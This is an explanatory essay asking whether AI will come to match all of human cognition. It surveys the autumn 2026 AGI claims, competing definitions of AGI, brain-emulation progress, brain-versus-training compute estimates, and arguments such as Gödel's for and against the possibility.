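# Will the growth of AI capabilities lead to systems that match all human cognition?

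## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with cognitive abilities roughly as broad and as strong as a human's. In the 1990s a small group of researchers pursued the idea, and much of their field thought them eccentric, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). AI systems have since improved quickly on almost every cognitive task that researchers measure. The widest gains have come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people infer that these systems, or their successors, will match everything the human mind can do, and some prominent people in the industry think they already do.

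### The claims of autumn 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). But he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). AGI's arrival once mattered legally, because terms of an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on it.

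A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a post saying that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Nvidia's hardware, as Free Press Journal reported in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. He had made the same declaration before, as TechRadar complained in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources.

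The AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, replied on September 10. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that researchers have never agreed on a test. Researchers have proposed many. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, listed ten very different tasks and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Many of the older proposals have not been tried on Astra. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted to Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at", but he did not name one.

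The claims became stronger in November. Dir.bg's *Sam Altman claims that artificial intelligence is already smarter than the best scientists* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI is now smarter than the best scientists in most cases, but gave no specific evidence. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers, which he had written with Anthropic's model Claude. Elon Musk took this to show that superintelligence, meaning intelligence well above the human level, had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that no AI can yet drive a car under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*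 (2026) includes the reply that a 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training.

NDTV treats the proof as settled. Inc. Russia more cautiously reports that by November 27 Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks and the main ones had succeeded, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not recognised it as solved. Musk and LeCun could both accept the proof and still disagree, because they have different abilities in mind.

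### How developers build and test a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network takes in the tokens so far and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Its error, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next token. For example, if the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over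 trillions of tokens.

This exercise is less narrow than it sounds, because a network that has to predict what follows "37 + 48 =", and thousands of sums like it, will do better if it can add. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues more generally that predicting text well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, so mastering language makes an open-ended range of tasks possible. He thinks the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. Musser contrasts this with people, for whom language is a separate faculty. Some patients with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics and play chess.

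A second stage, reinforcement learning, starts from the trained network. The model writes many attempts at a task and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An update then makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. The update needs only the scores, so nobody has to supply the right steps. Models trained this way often write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The method is easiest to apply where answers are easy to check, which is probably part of why models have improved so fast at mathematics and programming.

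Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used across all stages of training. A common approximation for the first stage is six operations per parameter per token, so a network of 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, in what Fried reports was the company's largest training run.

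Researchers compare models using benchmarks, sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that manages the model's memory, tools and turns during the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

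A system's performance, meaning its score, can also differ from its competence, the underlying ability that the benchmark's designers hoped to measure. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared language models on two earlier versions of ARC-AGI and on a ranking by users' preferences, and found that the model that did better on one often did not do better on the other. They conclude that evaluators should stop looking for a hidden trait called intelligence and measure how widely and reliably a system performs. This is sensible advice for choosing a tool, but it is less helpful for understanding how the system gets its answers.

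### Which abilities, and whose

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, none of which is a fact about minds. The definition is also looser than "all human cognition", because "most" allows failure at a large minority of tasks and "economically valuable" excludes unpaid work. It is stricter in requiring autonomy, since a person who always works under instruction can still match human cognition. OpenAI has also used the definition "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson responded by asking which humans, and smarter at what.

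Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he defines AGI as human-level cognition across the full range of abilities, and that in 2026 he expected it within two to three years. He had earlier named learning from new experience, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved, Tom's Guide reports in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Under his definition, a system with even one lasting gap would not count as AGI.

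*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, rates systems separately on breadth and level of performance instead of giving a single yes or no. A pocket calculator is narrow and superhuman. A general system is "emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "competent" at the median of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" above everyone. The paper puts the ChatGPT of 2023 in the emerging class, so by that scheme a weak kind of AGI is several years old and the current disagreement is about the level.

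*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it at least equals the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard map of human abilities in intelligence testing: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. DeepMind researchers (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues) published their own list of ten in March 2026. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* presents those ten as abilities that the company hypothesises will matter, and no list of this kind is an established finding.

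A formula from Dhar and colleagues makes the differences easier to see. Let *f*(*t*) be a model's score on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and *q*(*t*) the weight on that task, with the weights summing to one. In its simplest form the model's generality is the weighted average

G = Σ *q*(*t*) · *f*(*t*).

OpenAI's charter in effect weights tasks by economic value, while Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten abilities equally. But matching all human cognition requires *f*(*t*) to reach the human bar on every task that counts, not just on average. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90% under equal weights and still fail. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can also have the same mean when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. Walsh's example of the eight-year-old and LeCun's of the learner driver both depend on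 current systems failing at easy things.

The answer depends as much on the standard of performance as on the range of tasks. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, uses most human experts as the standard and most intellectual tasks on a computer as the range. He leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from November 2026, he gave Anthropic's newest model a series of projects. It produced a research paper with a clever design that ran to 182 pages, because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. He called the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", meaning a system that is at expert level in much of its range and well below it in places. The same model would look better compared with a median adult, at least on a computer, and worse compared with the best human in each field. No person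 meets that last standard either, since nobody is the best mathematician, novelist and nurse at once.

It also matters whether one system has to do everything, because abilities spread over several systems don't make one general system unless somebody combines them. The AGI Society notes, for example, that OpenAI credited an unreleased model more capable than Astra with a proposed solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

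Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a deeper problem with the word "cognitive". In a 2024 essay in *Science*, *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, she observed that AGI's advocates had narrowed their aim from everything humans can do to cognitive tasks alone, and that many who study biological intelligence doubt that these can be separated from the rest. Psychologists have found that people's thinking rests on bodily and emotional experience, and people rely heavily on understanding and learning from one another. Driving, for example, is hard to classify because it combines perception, prediction and judgement about what strangers will do with a little turning of a wheel. One possible reply is that adults who become paralysed reason as well as before. That is decent evidence that mature thought needs little movement, but it doesn't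 show whether such thought could have developed without a body. The objection is most serious for definitions that include the word "all", and does little to weaken Mollick's.

Whether an AI system is conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be that system, is a separate question. Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people now say "AGI" when they mean consciousness. A system could equal people on every task in this section and it would still be an open question whether it is conscious. An animal may well feel pain without being able to do any of these tasks.

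### Three claims that people run together

The claim that AI will match the human mind can mean any of three things. The first is that a digital system could in principle match human cognition. This is false only if there is a hard barrier, a limit that no amount of computing, data or redesign could remove. The second is that the present trend in AI will produce such a system. A practical bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or a weakness in current training methods, could prevent that even if no hard barrier exists. The third is that a system that gives the same answers as people works in the same way. This claim goes beyond an output match, where the system performs as well as people by any method, to a process match, where it uses steps and representations like theirs.

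A child who has learned to add in columns needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. With enough paper, she can then add numbers of any length. An engineer could instead build adding machines that store every answer. Two-digit numbers need a table of 10,000 entries, three-digit numbers need a million, and each further digit multiplies the table by 100. The first few models would show excellent progress, but then the engineer would run out of memory. A machine can match the child at addition, since an ordinary calculator with enough memory can do it, but extending this engineer's line of machines would not produce one that does.

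The calculator example also shows how the second claim differs from the third. The calculator matches the child's answers, and soon surpasses them, using electronic circuits that operate on patterns of ones and zeros. A program might instead copy the child's column method exactly, including her slips, and give worse answers than the calculator. The claims are still partly connected, because if the trend does reach human cognition, then reaching it must have been possible. But it could still be possible if the trend fails, and the trend's success would not show that the machine thinks as people do.

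The standard vocabulary for this comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The child and the calculator both compute sums, so they agree at this level. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses. The child uses decimal columns with carrying, while the calculator uses binary logic. The implementation level is the physical medium, such as neurons or silicon. An output match is agreement at the computational level, and a process match is agreement at the algorithmic level. Everyone grants that computers and brains differ in implementation, so that difference alone can't settle whether they match in output or in process.

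Another tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose it is an even bet whether a model adds by a general method or recalls sums it has seen, and it correctly answers 37 + 48. A model with a general method might get this right 99% of the time, and one that relies on memory 90%, because the sum is common. The ratio is 1.1, so the odds barely change. If the model had instead correctly answered a new sum of two twelve-digit numbers, the probabilities might be 95% and 1%, and the odds would rise to 95 to 1.

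The same twelve-digit answer is almost no help in deciding whether the model adds the way a child does, since any sound method would produce it. Mistakes can be more useful. A child who forgets to carry writes 75 for 37 + 48, and if a model made the same kind of mistake on many sums, that would be some evidence that it uses a similar procedure.

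## The argument that nothing known rules it out

The case that a digital system could in principle match human cognition starts from physics, and it would be the same if no AI system had ever been built. In numbered steps it goes like this:

1. A physical system, the brain, produces human cognition.
2. A computer can simulate the physics of that system to any precision that makes a difference.
3. Cognition depends on how the system's parts interact, not on what material they consist of.
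4. So some computer program matches human cognition.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who had described the universal computer in 1936, supplied much of this argument in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He argued that a digital computer with enough memory can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, so nobody needs to build a new machine for each job. He also pointed out that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer was entirely mechanical, so electricity can't be essential to computing, and computers and nerves are only superficially alike in using it. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch went further, proposing that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary digital computer can imitate a quantum computer, but for some problems the best known methods take exponentially longer as the problem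 grows.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a version based on the brain. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will at some point be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would amount to AI at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that such AI will arrive unless a "defeater" prevents it, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. This goes further than the four steps above because it also predicts what people will manage to do.

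This use of "emulate" comes from a 2008 technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a woman's diary may write convincingly in her style, but if someone asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation of her brain would recall the event or report that it couldn't. Emulation is an indirect way to get the right answers, but it gives the argument a fallback, since copying a brain might work even if nobody ever understands intelligence.

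Few scientists dispute step 1. Rejecting it in a way that matters here means believing that something nonphysical affects neurons. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this kind, and he adds that people might be able to emulate even a nonphysical influence on behaviour.

### Does the brain have to be a computer?

Philosophers disagree about whether brains compute at all. Michael Kirchhoff argues that the success of computational models in neuroscience is no evidence that they do. One standard model of early vision uses a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian to pick out edges in an image. Kirchhoff explains in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley* that the exact function involves a curve that extends to infinity and numbers with infinitely many digits, and that no nervous system contains either. But he accepts that a computer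 can approximate the function as closely as anyone likes. Step 2 requires only this kind of approximation, so it can hold even if brains don't compute, just as forecasters can simulate the weather although it isn't a computer.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of early AI, suggested a more troublesome version, which is reconstructed in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?* (Topper, 2023). A soap film on a wire frame settles into the shape with the least area without calculating anything. If brains produce intelligent behaviour in a similar way, we can't judge how hard thinking is to compute from how easily people do it. Simulating the brain's physics would still work, but at the finest level it would mean tracking trillions of trillions of atoms. Topper says he later decided that the argument fails, but it still seems to raise a valid point about how much computation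 might be needed. A laptop can find the shape of a soap film by dividing the surface into small triangles and moving their corners until the area stops shrinking. It can ignore the individual molecules because surface tension accounts for their combined effect. Nobody yet knows whether the brain's physics can be simplified to a similar degree.

Another objection is that the brain works with continuous quantities, while a digital computer works with discrete ones. Turing answered this by describing an analogue machine that calculates π and gives a slightly different reading each time. A digital computer can imitate it by choosing at random among values near 3.14, with suitable probabilities. More generally, noise limits how much detail in a continuous signal can matter. If a voltage varies over 100 millivolts and random noise blurs it by about one millivolt, the receiving cell can distinguish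 roughly 100 levels, which seven binary digits can represent. Small rounding errors may still grow until the simulation diverges from the particular brain it copied. But slightly different thermal noise would make the brain itself diverge too, and matching human cognition doesn't require predicting exactly what a particular person will do.

Quantum effects would be a more serious obstacle if thought depended on them. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that it does, and that no algorithm can reproduce the processes involved, partly for reasons connected with Gödel's theorem. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. Those systems would not be digital computers, though, so if Penrose were right, the systems at issue here would face a hard barrier. The physical evidence is against him. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the required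 quantum states would survive in neurons for at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a nerve impulse takes about a thousandth of a second, but Penrose's defenders dispute Tegmark's assumptions. If thought depended only on ordinary quantum effects, without Penrose's uncomputable ones, simulating it would only require more computation.

### The cost of changing the material

People often object to step 3 that a simulated storm leaves everyone dry. But a simulated calculator gives real sums, and cognition, at least as tests measure it, is more like the sums than like the rain. (John Searle's objection that such a program would understand nothing grants the outputs and disputes what lies behind them.)

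A better objection is about efficiency. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do and that people could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material. She argues that no description of the brain meets both conditions.

Chirimuuta asks the reader to imagine sending signals with a forearm. An arm that is either up or down carries one bit, while an arm held at any of 32 angles the observer can distinguish carries five. But the second code depends on the arm's range of movement, so it won't work with a lamp that is only ever on or off. She argues that brains evolved under strong pressure to save energy, and so came to use whatever properties living cells offered. Most of the brain's signals are carried by local chemical reactions,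 which use little energy, and the fast and long-distance ones by electrical impulses, which use a lot. On her account, a model of the brain that is simple enough to run on silicon will leave out things the brain uses, and one that includes them will take too many resources to run. She concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible.

Her conclusion applies only to human-like AGI, by which she means a system with consciousness and understanding that works by approximating the brain's algorithms. She allows that digital networks may develop an "alien" kind of intelligence, and perhaps already have. Her argument is therefore about emulating the brain, and it leaves open whether a different method could get the same results. She also says explicitly that her argument concerns whether such a system is feasible, not whether it is possible in principle.

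Even as an argument against emulation, this reasoning has a gap. The brain uses a chemical detail to do a job efficiently, but that doesn't show that the job needs that detail. A chip might do the same job with more parts and more power. Chirimuuta quotes figures of about 17 watts for the brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, a ratio of roughly 120,000, but companies pay for 2 megawatts without much trouble. The deciding figure would be the resources needed to simulate both chemical and electrical signalling in a whole circuit, and she says that this estimate still needs to be made.

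The evidence on how much detail matters is mixed. She notes that a very simplified model of one piece of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. But changes in the connections between neurons depend on chemistry that artificial networks leave out, and those networks learn at very different rates from animals.

### How far emulation has got

A brain emulation would settle much of this directly. To build one, researchers need recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring (called a connectome), and a model that runs. They have made progress on all three, mostly in very small animals.

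The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reported that nobody had yet built a digital worm that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues describe newer models, with simulated bodies, that reproduce specific behaviours. The connectome shows which cells connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how that changes with hunger or experience. Recordings of living worms have covered only about half the neurons at once.

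The most striking recent demonstrations involve the fruit fly. In March 2026 The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon Systems had connected a complete emulated fly brain to a virtual body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Its brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the program activates the corresponding sensory neurons. Activity spreads through the network, and a handful of output neurons then set speed, turning, grooming and feeding. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.

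But the handful of output neurons stands in for more than 1,000 in a real fly. Controllers separate from the network move the legs, and developers had trained them to imitate walking flies. The team chose by hand how strongly some neurons should affect the body. Signals from the eyes enter the model but hardly affect behaviour, so the company calls them "decorative". Learning, hormones and changes of internal state are largely missing. So the work is decent evidence that wiring alone carries a good deal of information about feeding and grooming, but even Eon Systems doesn't present it as proof that wiring is enough for everything a fly does.

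In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. Within days programmers had connected it to video games, and Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, took the results as validation of the map's practical use. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber demonstration had said that it was overtrained on a single music track and barely used the visual input. When a trained program is attached to a brain map, the program can produce behavior that is then wrongly attributed to the map.

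A June 2026 study, described in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, traced how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body. The map shows many local circuits that coordinate with one another, which counts against a central controller. An emulated brain without those circuits may lack part of what produces the behaviour.

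Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked 104 of its neurons. Some teams have run simulations approaching the human brain in scale, but with simplified neurons and no human wiring map, so they test computers more than theories of the brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short companion to the longer study, names the shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

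Money is part of the reason. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The mouse figure matches the low end of the Wellcome Trust's estimate of $7–21 billion for proofreading alone, which Schons cites in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

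Nobody has fully emulated any animal's brain. The failure to emulate even a worm's after 40 years should lower confidence that a connectome provides most of what is needed to emulate a brain. This failure is weaker evidence against step 2, because researchers have lacked the measurements to put into the simulation.

### Comparing brains with training runs

Carlsmith estimated how many operations per second would be enough to match what the brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he trusts most estimates the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms. A simple version assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons), 0.1 to 1 impulse per second through each synapse, and 1 to 100 operations per impulse, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts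 the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. He stresses that the science is far from settled.

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so multiplying these rates by 10⁹ gives a rough total of the operations a brain performs while growing up and getting some education. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10²⁶.

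| Brain's rate (operations per second) | Total over 30 years | GPT-4's training as a multiple | Grok 4's training as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

If each of the 100,000 or more processors that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second for 100 days, together they would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, which also exceeds the figure in every row but the last.

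The comparison provides very little evidence about algorithms, so it doesn't show that AI has caught up with the brain. Carlsmith's figures are for hardware that would be enough with the right software, and he warns that the software may be very hard to create. In 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer could already perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is above his whole central range, but nobody knew how to program it to match the brain. Similarly, the engineer who built ever larger addition tables could have bought any amount of hardware without getting closer to a general method.

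The totals also cover different things. The brain's total includes everything it does in 30 years, not only learning, and leaves out the evolution that shaped it before birth. A neural network starts from random numbers, so training has to supply what a brain gets from both evolution and learning. Training can be extremely repetitive. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself to master Go, while a person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. Memory and the speed at which data moves around the machine also matter, but the table doesn't include them.

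Training runs would have passed 10²⁴ operations whether or not current methods can match human cognition, because companies would have bought the chips either way. Passing that mark is therefore little evidence for either view, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The comparison does help test one explanation for failure. If training runs had been a million times too small even by the middle estimate, a shortage of computing power could have explained every remaining weakness. That explanation is now hard to defend unless the brain's finer details matter, which they might. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take 10¹⁸ operations per second with simple spiking neurons, 10²² with detailed electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ with the cell's chemistry included. The cluster in the Astra example would provide 10²⁰.

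### How much is it worth that nobody has found a barrier?

It depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose someone begins with a 30% probability that a hard barrier exists, and let *d* be the chance that researchers would have found it by now if it did. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a barrier after a search that has found nothing:

P(barrier | none found) = 0.3 × (1 − *d*) / [0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7].

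If *d* is 50%, the result is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. If *d* is 10%, it is 0.27/0.97, or about 28%, so the long search has barely lowered the original 30%. The 30% is only an illustration, but the result depends on *d* for other starting values too. People who say "there is no known barrier" rarely say how hard anyone has looked.

The answer probably varies with the kind of barrier. Physicists have tested the forces that act on atoms at body temperature extremely thoroughly, so they would have had many chances to detect a barrier that consisted of new physics in the brain. With *d* at 90%, the probability falls to 4%. A barrier in the way billions of neurons work together would be harder to detect, because neuroscientists can't yet record every neuron in any animal's brain at once. Better recordings might not be enough either. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording,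 who applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor whose every part they could observe. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but did not explain how the chip processed information. If these methods can't explain a simple chip, researchers who use them on a brain could easily miss a barrier there.

Turing noticed a related weakness in the opposing argument. People in 1950 were confident that no machine would ever learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new, and he thought they were generalising from the small, single-purpose machines they had seen. Machines have since learned from experience, and they use words well enough to have taken over much of the world's programming. Each success rules out a possible barrier, which is better evidence that none exists than a search that found none.

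The existence of people is even better evidence. Chalmers argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, engineers who have foresight should be able to produce it too, and faster. People's existence shows that ordinary matter can be intelligent, but it is weaker evidence about what engineers can do. Evolution also produced living cells, and nobody has yet built one from simple chemicals. Evolution may also have needed enormous luck to produce human intelligence, and our existence doesn't show that the odds were good, because we would be here to consider the question only if it had succeeded. Neither point suggests a hard barrier for a digital system, and on present evidence it seems reasonable to put the probability of such a barrier well below a half.

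### Method, cost and date

If the argument succeeds, it shows that a suitable program exists, in the same sense that a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem existed before Andrew Wiles found one in the 1990s, but it gives no method for finding the program. Chalmers listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible routes, and doubted only the last. Today's language models use machine learning, and nothing in the physics favours that route over the others or guarantees that its present form is good enough. The amount of computation needed is just as uncertain. The estimates above for running a brain-like system range from 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, and none of them includes the work of finding the program.

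Chalmers, the statistician I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil all believed that a machine could reach human-level intelligence, but they differed on when. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software, and that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise. He was prepared to defend only "within centuries".

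## Attempts to prove that machines cannot get there

A proof that some part of human cognition is beyond any computer would end the discussion, and several people have claimed to have one. Their arguments try to establish quite different things. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts them using the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can do and at what cost. He distinguishes five claims about producing language at a human level:

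- **Uncomputable:** no program could do it, however long it ran.
- **Intractable:** a program could do it, but the time needed would grow so fast with the size of the problem that no real computer would finish.
- **Unlearnable:** an efficient program exists, but a language model could not find it from any feasible amount of data.
- **Not representable:** no setting of the model's parameters would produce the right behaviour.
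- **Not a computation:** using language as people do isn't the kind of thing a program does at all, so looking for a program is a category error.

Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many of these arguments, including some that sound much stronger, are claims about learnability, or what a system can acquire through training. For example, LeCun argues that language models lack a world model, an internal account of how things behave that would let a system predict the consequences of an action. But he gives no argument that a neural network couldn't contain one, and universal approximation theorems suggest that a large enough network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. The remaining question is whether training on text will produce a world model.

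This finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy reads his opponents. When someone says that a model lacks a mechanism, he treats it by default as a claim about learning. That still seems fair to most of them, and it affects what kind of evidence to look for. Mathematicians might prove that a task is uncomputable, but researchers usually have to try a particular training method to find out whether it produces a particular mechanism.

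### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument for uncomputability starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal system F (a set of axioms and rules that a program could apply) that is rich enough for arithmetic. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, then there is a true arithmetical sentence G that F cannot prove. G is constructed so that it is true exactly when F does not prove it.

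The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows people surpass every machine. On his account, any machine that produces theorems corresponds to some formal system F, so it can't prove F's Gödel sentence, G. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, so the mathematician is not that machine, and the same holds for every other machine. Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) still counts it among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

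Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, G is true, and F can usually prove that conditional statement itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Nobody has shown that people could know this about a system complicated enough to describe their own mathematical thinking, and mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years on a system that Bertrand Russell showed to be inconsistent in 1902.

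The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated the problem with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". The sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this hardly shows that everyone else has a mental power that Lucas lacks.

Penrose's conclusion is more careful than many summaries of it. *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on the history of ideas about computing, quotes him as concluding that mathematicians don't use a "knowably sound calculation procedure" to find out what is true. They could still be using an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they can't recognise as sound. A trained neural network is an unsound procedure, since it sometimes gives wrong answers. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, but they can do so one at a time without knowing whether any are left.

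AI's recent successes in mathematics don't refute Lucas, because he never denied that a machine could find proofs within a formal system. But nearly everything mathematicians publish can be written as a proof within a standard formal system, so even if Lucas were right, the difference between people and machines might never appear in published mathematics.

### Complex systems and hard problems

Landgrebe and Smith, an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. The parts of such a system interact in ways that keep changing, and its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings. They hold that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer, and conclude that AGI is impossible. In an endorsement printed with the book,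 the AI researcher Walid Saba calls it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI.

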